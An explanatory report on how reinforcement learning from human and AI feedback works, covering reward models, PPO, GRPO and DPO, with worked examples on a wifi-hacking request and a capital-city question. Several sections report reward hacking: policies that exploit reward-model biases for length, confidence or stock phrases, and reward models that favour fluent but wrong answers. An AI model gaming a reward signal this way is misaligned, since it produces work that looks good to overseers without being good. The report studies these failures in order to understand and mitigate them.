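# Reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback: how it works and what it does to refusals and factual accuracy

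## What preference training adds to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes some or all of those judgements. Both are forms of preference training, which developers apply late in building a chat assistant, once the model can write fluent text. They use it to shape whether the model follows instructions, what tone it takes and when it declines to answer. This training does not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

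### The base model

Preference training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge, which base models acquire in training, but they are not trained specifically to use it to answer questions.

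The rest of this report uses two prompts as examples. The first asks for help with something illegal: "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" On a web page, the text after that sentence might be instructions, a joke, a scolding, or other people asking the same question. A base model gives each continuation some probability, so its output depends on the prompt's wording and on chance. The second prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The answer is Canberra, but many people have written Sydney, which is larger and more famous. Training on prediction rewards matching the text whether or not it is true, so the model gives common mistakes some probability. Large models now get this question right, but it stands in for harder ones whose correct answers appear on fewer pages.

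In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that a language model's training objective, predicting the next token on a web page, is different from the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They added that making a model bigger does not by itself fix this mismatch.

A base model can already write a decent refusal to the wifi request, but it does not do so dependably. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations with a polite assistant, 4,600 words in total, before the user's question. None of the conversations contained a refusal, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because they continued in the character of that assistant.

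### Learning from examples

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write example answers to many prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. For the wifi request, a worker might write two sentences that decline and explain why. After enough examples, the model replies to the user's text instead of continuing it as if it were a forum page.

SFT is limited because each training step raises the probability of the worker's words without taking into account what the model would have written instead. Suppose the model's next most likely reply to the wifi request is a list of password-cracking tools. Nothing in SFT marks that reply as bad. Its probability falls only because all the probabilities must add up to one, and the probability of a harmless alternative may fall just as much.

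Many qualities also have no single right text to copy, including safety, politeness, harmlessness and tone, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical perspective. A model that imitates a modest, honest expert may also sound honest without being so. For example, Askell and colleagues described a model that implies it can book a flight because the people in its training text could. They were discussing prompting, but the problem applies equally to training a model to copy examples.

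Askell and colleagues also measured what comparisons add. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) either to imitate good examples or to tell better from worse, then tested how accurately each model picked out the good option. The models trained on comparisons did much better on tasks with many degrees of quality, such as ranking summaries, but there was little difference on most yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether code passes its tests. The experiment tested models as judges rather than as writers of answers, so it is indirect evidence about chat assistants. It suggests that comparisons would help more with the wifi request, where replies can be better or worse by many degrees, than with a question whose right answer is simply "Canberra".

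### Learning from judgements

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, an action is a whole answer and the policy is the model itself.

Suppose the policy writes ten answers to the wifi request. Six decline and get a reward of 1, and four explain how to break in and get 0. An update then makes the answers that scored above the average of 0.6 a little more likely and the others a little less likely. These small changes add up over thousands of prompts. Unlike SFT, this procedure trains the model on its own answers, including the bad ones.

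For the same reason, it can only work with what the model already produces, which is why SFT usually comes first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes a model being trained to use a search tool. Before any SFT, its search queries were malformed, every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat. Fine-tuning on examples fixed this without any change to the reward.

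The reward is easy to define in chess, where the rules settle who won, but nobody has a formula for a good answer. A rule such as "refuse any request that contains the word hack" would make a model refuse to help someone who wants to protect their own network. Writing ideal answers takes time and skill, and for some tasks people cannot do it at all. Picking the better of two answers is usually easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) aimed their method at tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

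Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, initially asked people to rate texts on an absolute scale, but found that people struggled to do this consistently. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons between texts were almost as useful as absolute ratings. Comparisons are also noisy. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

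### The pipeline in outline

Put together, the classic procedure has five steps:

1. A developer trains a base model on a large body of text.
2. SFT on example answers turns it into a model that replies to requests.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge says which is better. One such judgement is a comparison. For the wifi request, the judge might prefer a refusal that suggests asking the neighbour for the password over a list of cracking tools.
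4. A second model, the reward model, trains on the comparisons until it can predict the judge's choices. It can then give any answer a single score, including answers that no judge has ever read.
5. The fine-tuned model becomes the policy. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers with high scores.

RLHF and RLAIF differ only at step 3, where the judge is a person in RLHF and a language model in RLAIF. The language model often works from written instructions, as in the Constitutional AI method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Some versions of RLAIF skip the comparisons and use scores directly from the judging model, but the difference from RLHF is still who judges.

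Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read, so the developer collects a limited number of judgements and trains a reward model on them to predict how much the judges would like other answers. The policy is then trained on these predictions, which can be wrong.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which showed better behaviour. A typical judgement took three to five seconds. They trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy to score well on that model. The system learned most of the tasks without access to the game score or the robot's built-in reward. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. With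 about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught it new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. For summaries, training on 60,000 comparisons produced what the researchers called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. The judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers thought the models copied because copying is an easy way to be accurate, and because some judges may have checked for copying as a shortcut. The training worked as designed, but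 the judges rewarded something slightly different from what the researchers wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected a large set of careful comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their models beat both the human-written summaries and much larger models trained only with supervised learning.

By then the method needed a broader target than a good summary, and Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. By their definition, a helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for any details it lacks. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and is truthful about its abilities and knowledge. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help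 with dangerous acts, and ideally recognises such requests when they are disguised.

These aims conflict, as in the wifi request, where the most helpful reply to the user harms the neighbour. Askell and colleagues accepted this and said the best behaviour would be a compromise. They also granted that all three criteria are partly subjective, and that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures. They thought honesty was the most objective of the three, and suggested that training for it might need less human input.

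In 2022 both companies applied the full pipeline to general assistants. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using requests that customers had sent to the company's models. Human judges ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and, highest, GPT-3 after reinforcement learning on comparisons. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. These rankings measure preference, however, and people can prefer a wrong answer. At Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported promising results but raised the concern that such methods might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies to appear in subtler situations.

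### Preference training in 2026

Preference training is now used alongside reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer. The program might compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run the model's code against tests, and the reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. RLVR therefore needs no preference judgments or reward model. A program can easily check an answer like "Canberra", but it can't easily check whether a reply to the wifi request is tactful.

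How much preference training a developer uses depends on what the model is for. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), JetBrains used none in the reinforcement learning of its Mellum 2 model because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set. *What Broke &amp; Why* reports that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says Zyphra used it in a short final stage to polish chat, after three stages that consisted almost entirely of checkable problems. DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself grades answers that are hard to check, using written criteria and only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic still uses human judgement, and lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers in the document that accompanied its Claude Fable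 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models in 2026. The term RLHF is also used more loosely now. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses it for a training run in which a ready-made reward model supplied every score and the developers used none of the human choices in the dataset that supplied their prompts.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on its latest open models, describes how a current system combines these methods. NVIDIA first trains the larger model, Super, with SFT on chat, safety, reasoning and agent tasks. It then runs reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward at once, using either a checking program or a reward model to score answers, depending on the type of prompt. (In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, RLHF was still a separate stage after the checkable tasks.) NVIDIA then trains several specialists from the resulting model, including an "alignment teacher" for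 chat, which learns mainly through RLHF. A grading model compares each of this teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4.

In the last main stage, a single student model learns from all the specialists. It writes its own answers and shifts its token probabilities towards those of the specialist for that kind of prompt. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of this stage and 30% in the second, when NVIDIA concentrated on chat quality and vision.

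## How human comparisons become a reward score

What a reward model learns depends on who made the comparisons, which answers they saw and what instructions they had. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their data collection in detail in 2022, and they handled harmful requests very differently when collecting it.

### Collecting the comparisons

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test checked, among other things, whether candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive text as the researchers did. The contractors then read prompts with four to nine answers each and ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from OpenAI's customers and the rest written by contractors. The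 contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but later told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Under the training instructions, a contractor could reasonably have ranked a working list of password-cracking tools above a refusal to help with the neighbour's wifi.

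*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the worker chose between two answers, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it collected the two kinds of judgement separately. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* answer, which counted as the worse of the pair in training.

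Suppose a worker asks for help hacking the wifi and gets two replies, a refusal and a list of tools. The worker picks the list, and the conversation continues with a model that is already cooperating. Anthropic chose this design to let workers explore how far a model would go. But later turns contain few good answers to a harmful request, so the data mostly taught the reward model what to avoid. Anthropic partly blamed this for its early models' evasive replies.

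Anthropic gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the company discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, a rate the researchers called poor. The researchers had selected workers for the quality of their writing, without first testing how often the workers agreed with them.

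### From choices to scores

Both companies built the reward model from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues replaced its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. Below, r(A) is the score of answer A.

The scores get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

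The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same score, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. As the gap between their scores grows, the probability gets closer to 1 for the higher-scoring answer and to 0 for the other.

Suppose an untuned reward model gives 1.2 to a refusal that suggests asking the neighbour for the password, and 0.2 to the list of cracking tools. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the refusal is 0.73. Now a judge does prefer it. Training measures the error of the prediction with a loss:

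loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

Here the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31. A perfectly confident and correct prediction would have a loss of 0. If the judge had preferred the list, the loss would have been −log(0.27), or 1.31.

Each update changes the model's parameters a little to reduce the loss. This pushes the better answer's score up and the worse answer's score down with equal strength. The strength is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 in the example. If the scores were free to move on their own and the step size were 0.5, one update would take them to about 1.33 and 0.07. The predicted probability would rise to 0.78 and the loss would fall to 0.25. Larger mistakes produce stronger pushes:

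| Score of the preferred answer minus the other | Predicted probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so an update on the wifi comparison also changes the scores of answers to other prompts. The model can therefore come to favour a refusal to help with a burglary even if no judge has ever seen that refusal. It can also learn to reward an accidental feature of the preferred answers, such as their length, in answers to any prompt.

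When judges disagree about a pair of answers, their choices push the gap between the two scores in opposite directions. If 73 out of 100 prefer the refusal and 27 prefer the list, the pushes balance when the refusal scores about 1.0 higher. The gap reflects how often people choose one answer over the other. It doesn't show whether the 27 were careless or had a serious objection.

Comparisons also give no information about how answers to different prompts relate. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the wifi request would not change the gaps between those scores, so the loss would stay the same. The refusal and "Canberra" could therefore both score 1.2 without being equally good. To set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

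When they shuffled all the pairs from the rankings together, a single answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after one pass, fitting its training data at the expense of new comparisons. They solved this by grouping all the pairs from one prompt and averaging the loss over them. This also took less computation, since the model had to process each answer only once.

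### How accurate reward models are

A reward model is usually judged by how often it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose, using comparisons that were not in its training data. To test whether reward models also predict the choices of new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the remaining group.

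The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, which limits how high these figures could be. Even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would score between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement was spread across the prompts.

Accuracy also falls as the answers improve. Anthropic tested one reward model on three sets of comparisons. Its accuracy was 74% on answers from the company's initial assistant, which had no preference training, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and 67% on answers from models already trained with RLHF. Good answers resemble one another more, and the training data contained fewer of them. RLHF is supposed to make the policy's answers better, so the scores become less reliable as it succeeds.

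Later benchmarks replaced people's preferences with answers that can be independently checked as right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six categories. In most categories, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, a widely used test with two answers per prompt. The best model, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1. It scored 96.7 on safety and 84.6 on spotting factual errors, but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

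The high safety score is weak evidence of whether the reward model would also reward unnecessary refusals. Each safety item contained one answer that did not comply with the request and three that did, so a reward model that favoured refusals everywhere would also score well.

A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest scorers helped little because they and the policy had different starting models. The researchers concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier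 found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

### Mixing helpful and harmless data

Anthropic had collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, so it could test what happens when one score covers both. It trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It trained each one on 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of helpfulness data from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points.

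Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance (about 50%) on the other, which means they had learned to prefer the wrong answers there. Helpfulness data rewards answers that do what the user asks, so a model trained only on that data tends to score the list of cracking tools above the refusal. A model trained only on red-team data learns the reverse, and may prefer a polite refusal even when the request is harmless.

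Mixed data largely solved this problem for the reward models, especially the larger ones, which were more accurate on both kinds of comparison and less sensitive to the exact proportions. When the researchers kept the data fixed and increased the weight of the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggested that a reward model may first classify the request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones.

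The experiment shows a conflict between these two datasets, part of which may come from how Anthropic collected them. Nearly all the red-team prompts came from people trying to cause trouble, and the workers' choices steered the conversations towards harm. Anthropic thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others have workers choose the better answer instead.

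### Disagreement among labelers

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score regardless of who is asking or judging. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, so the data could seldom show where people disagreed. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the model on the preferences of a particular group working under OpenAI's instructions. They added that the average preference may be the wrong target in some cases, such as when a text mainly affects a minority.

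*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method's problems into those that better practice could address and those that would require a different method. The first group includes the difficulty of choosing representative labelers, careless mistakes, and labelers who sabotage the data. This classification assumes that well-chosen, careful people would give a usable signal.

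More recent evidence from mental health casts some doubt on this. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, and those about attention-deficit disorder were the least disputed.

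Much of the disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for how well they made clear the limits of an AI system. A colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. An average of 3 matches neither view, and collecting more ratings would not bring the two views closer together.

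The study had only three raters, and they rated answers on a scale instead of comparing them. Comparisons would remove some of this disagreement, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better. Comparisons would not settle whether a good answer must include an explicit disclaimer. The two psychiatrists might well choose differently between an answer with a disclaimer and a warmer one without it, and the reward model would reflect only how often each kind of answer was chosen.

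### Facts that labelers cannot check

The loss has no term for truth, so if a labeler believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and prefers the answer that says so, the update raises the score of "Sydney" and lowers the score of "Canberra". Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking on them.

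The resulting reward models could make the same kind of mistake. One test item asked how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a web search. The worse answer was a fluent explanation of the Electoral College with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). Anthropic's reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. On the full test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest model chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people, but in each of its three most confident mistakes it scored a polished, misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. Researchers had written the misleading election answer, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

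Casper and colleagues considered it a fundamental problem that people cannot reliably judge difficult work and that a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what looks good. They cited a 2022 experiment in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Labelers may also favour answers that agree with them, as a later section discusses.

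Recent reward models catch many factual errors, as their RewardBench 2 scores show. However, two language models labeled the benchmark's answers for accuracy, and it includes only those on which they agreed, so it contains few errors that both would miss.

### A preference for length

Longer answers are often more complete, so people sometimes have good reason to prefer them. Reward models can learn from this to favor length in general. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between the length of an answer and its score from a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. The paper's proposed method reduced the correlation only to 0.468, the lowest among the methods compared.

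An obvious remedy is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model. The answers became shorter but more confident, and the model got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, though its results on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers' explanation is that the reward model also gives higher scores to confident answers, so when longer answers no longer earned a higher reward, training made the answers more confident instead.

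This kind of shift is easy to miss because developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy then writes new answers that exploit whatever the correction left in place. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set can tell whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far. None of the 30 published correction methods they reviewed reported the evidence needed to show that it worked. They recommend optimising answers against the corrected reward, then checking for changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy.

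Reward models can encourage habits other than length. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy to reply to counselling patients and another to write short stories, each with a reward model built from human preferences. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". A labeler comparing two stories would have no reason to object to a galactic setting, because the repetition is visible only across many stories.

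To remedy this, Baldo and colleagues look for such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's latest answers and describes any suspicious pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every new answer and subtracts half a point for each listed pattern it contains. Late in training, this method raised the average score on an independent counselling benchmark from 3.39 to 3.84, and on a creative writing benchmark from 56.0 to 60.8. They also tried retraining the reward model on these patterns, but the policy still learned to raise its score at the expense of quality.

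## How the model is trained against the score

A reward model's errors are likely to be largest on kinds of answers that no judge compared, and a policy trained only to raise the score could start producing those answers. Developers therefore reward the policy for high scores and penalize it for moving away from the model it started as.

### The objective

Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

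average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The average reward is the mean score the reward model gives the policy's answers. The starting model is usually the SFT model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it for comparison. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the policy's answers. It is 0 if the probabilities haven't changed, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β (beta) is the amount subtracted from the average reward for each nat of divergence.

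*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers close to the kinds the reward model scores accurately, and it keeps them varied, since the policy might otherwise give the same high-scoring answer every time.

Suppose the starting model complies with the wifi request 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all compliant replies count as one answer with a reward of −1, and all refusals as one answer with a reward of +1. The average reward is then −0.40. A policy that always refused would have an average reward of 1 but a KL divergence of 1.20, so at β = 1 its total would be −0.20. A policy that refuses 76% of the time has an average reward of 0.52 and a divergence of 0.45, for a total of 0.07, which is the highest any mixture of the two answers can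 reach.

The best mixture follows from a formula:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of "old probability × exp(reward / β)" over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. At the best mixture, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so reward − β × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

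At β = 1, compliance gets 0.7 × exp(−1) = 0.26 and refusal gets 0.3 × exp(1) = 0.82. Dividing each by their sum gives 24% and 76%. A smaller β makes movement cheaper, so the policy moves further:

| β | Compliance | Refusal | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 70% | 30% | −0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | 76% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 96% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.20 |

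Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had in the starting model. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability, whatever its reward.

These figures describe the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead adjust the model's parameters in small steps and stop, often well short of the ideal. The experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used β from 0.005 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, the ideal policy in the wifi example would comply about once in 200 million attempts.

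In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic set β, the weight on the divergence penalty, to only 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically stayed below 0.1 points of reward, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary. When the penalty is that small, how far the policy moves from the starting model depends mostly on how long training lasts.

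### One step of PPO

OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their 2022 assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. Suppose that, partway through training, the policy refuses the wifi request half the time and β is 0.1.

The policy first generates a batch of answers, and the reward model gives each refusal a score of +1 and each list of cracking tools −1.

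The program then applies the KL penalty token by token. For each token, it subtracts β × log(current probability / starting probability) from the reward. Over a whole answer, these penalties add up to β times the log ratio for that answer. Refusals have risen from 30% to 50%, so each gets a penalty of 0.1 × log(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.05, which reduces its reward to 0.95. Compliant answers have become rarer than at the start, so their penalty is negative and their reward rises slightly, to −0.97.

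A separate network, the value model, predicts the expected reward. PPO subtracts this prediction, called the baseline, from the actual reward to get the advantage. In this example, a perfect prediction would be −0.01, which gives refusals an advantage of 0.96 and compliant answers −0.96. Without a baseline, if every sampled answer to a prompt scored well, training would push up the probability of all of them, including the worst. These effects would cancel out over enough samples, but learning would be slower and noisier. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model as a copy of the reward model.

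Finally, PPO raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so PPO usually makes several updates from one batch, and the policy soon differs from the version that generated the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the answer was generated. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction, typically to 1.2 for a token in a good answer or 0.8 for one in a bad answer, PPO "clips" it, and the token stops affecting the updates. If each reply to the wifi request were a single token, this would happen when refusals had risen from 50% to 60% and compliance had fallen from 50% to 40%. The policy would then generate a new batch, and the same limits would apply around the new probabilities.

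Clipping limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but over thousands of batches these moves can still take it far from the starting model. The KL penalty discourages this because it grows with the policy's total distance from that model.

### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests that had nothing to do with their customers' requests. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give developers a reason to use unaligned models. As a remedy, they added a term to the objective:

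γ × average log probability of pretraining text

With this term, the model continues to be trained to predict ordinary text while it is trained to increase its reward, and γ (gamma) sets the weight of the text prediction. InstructGPT is the version trained this way.

Mixing pretraining text into PPO helped more on some tests than others. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 78.1%. PPO alone lowered this to 74.3%, while PPO with pretraining text raised it to 80.7%. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension that often involves counting or arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone 13.1 and the mixed model 15.2, so adding the text recovered little of the loss. The mixed model also scored below GPT-3 on translation and on SQuADv2, another reading test. After adding the pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues saw no large change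 in how much the contractors liked the answers.

Raising β was less effective. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of from the SFT model gave similar results. One likely reason is that the penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, so it did not directly limit changes in how the model handled other inputs.

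### REINFORCE and GRPO

PPO is cumbersome for language models because it uses four networks: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value model. Many developers use simpler algorithms that omit the value model.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, computes which direction to move the parameters to make each answer more likely, multiplies that direction by the answer's advantage, and updates the parameters by the result. The basic form doesn't need clipping because it uses each batch for only one update. The baseline can be as simple as the average reward of recent answers.

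Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get that answer's advantage. If six refusals get a reward of 1 and four compliant replies get 0, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each refusal has an advantage of 0.82 and each compliant reply has an advantage of −1.22.

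If all ten answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Because of the division, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 from a reward model produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0, so a difference that is mostly noise can change the policy as much as a real one.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues, at Stanford, showed that a developer can dispense with both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for the ideal solution and solves it for the reward instead of the probability:

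reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

Every policy is therefore the ideal solution for some reward, and its probabilities reveal that reward, apart from the unknown Z. But Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. In that difference, Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (log(new A / old A) − log(new B / old B)))

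Here "new A" is the probability that the policy gives to answer A, and "old A" is the probability that the starting model gives to it. DPO uses the same loss as reward-model training, but the scores come from the policy instead of a separate reward model, so reducing the loss changes the policy directly.

Before training, all the ratios are 1, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose 88 out of 100 judges prefer the refusal to the list of cracking tools, the share Bradley-Terry predicts for the earlier example's reward gap of 2. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when the logarithms of the two ratios differ by 2. They do at 76% refusals and 24% compliance, where the logarithms are 0.93 and −1.07. DPO therefore reaches the same policy as the ideal solution without computing a score.

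If all 100 judges preferred the refusal, the loss would keep falling however large the gap became. A separate reward model trained on the same choices would have the same problem, but PPO could still stop early or cap the scores.

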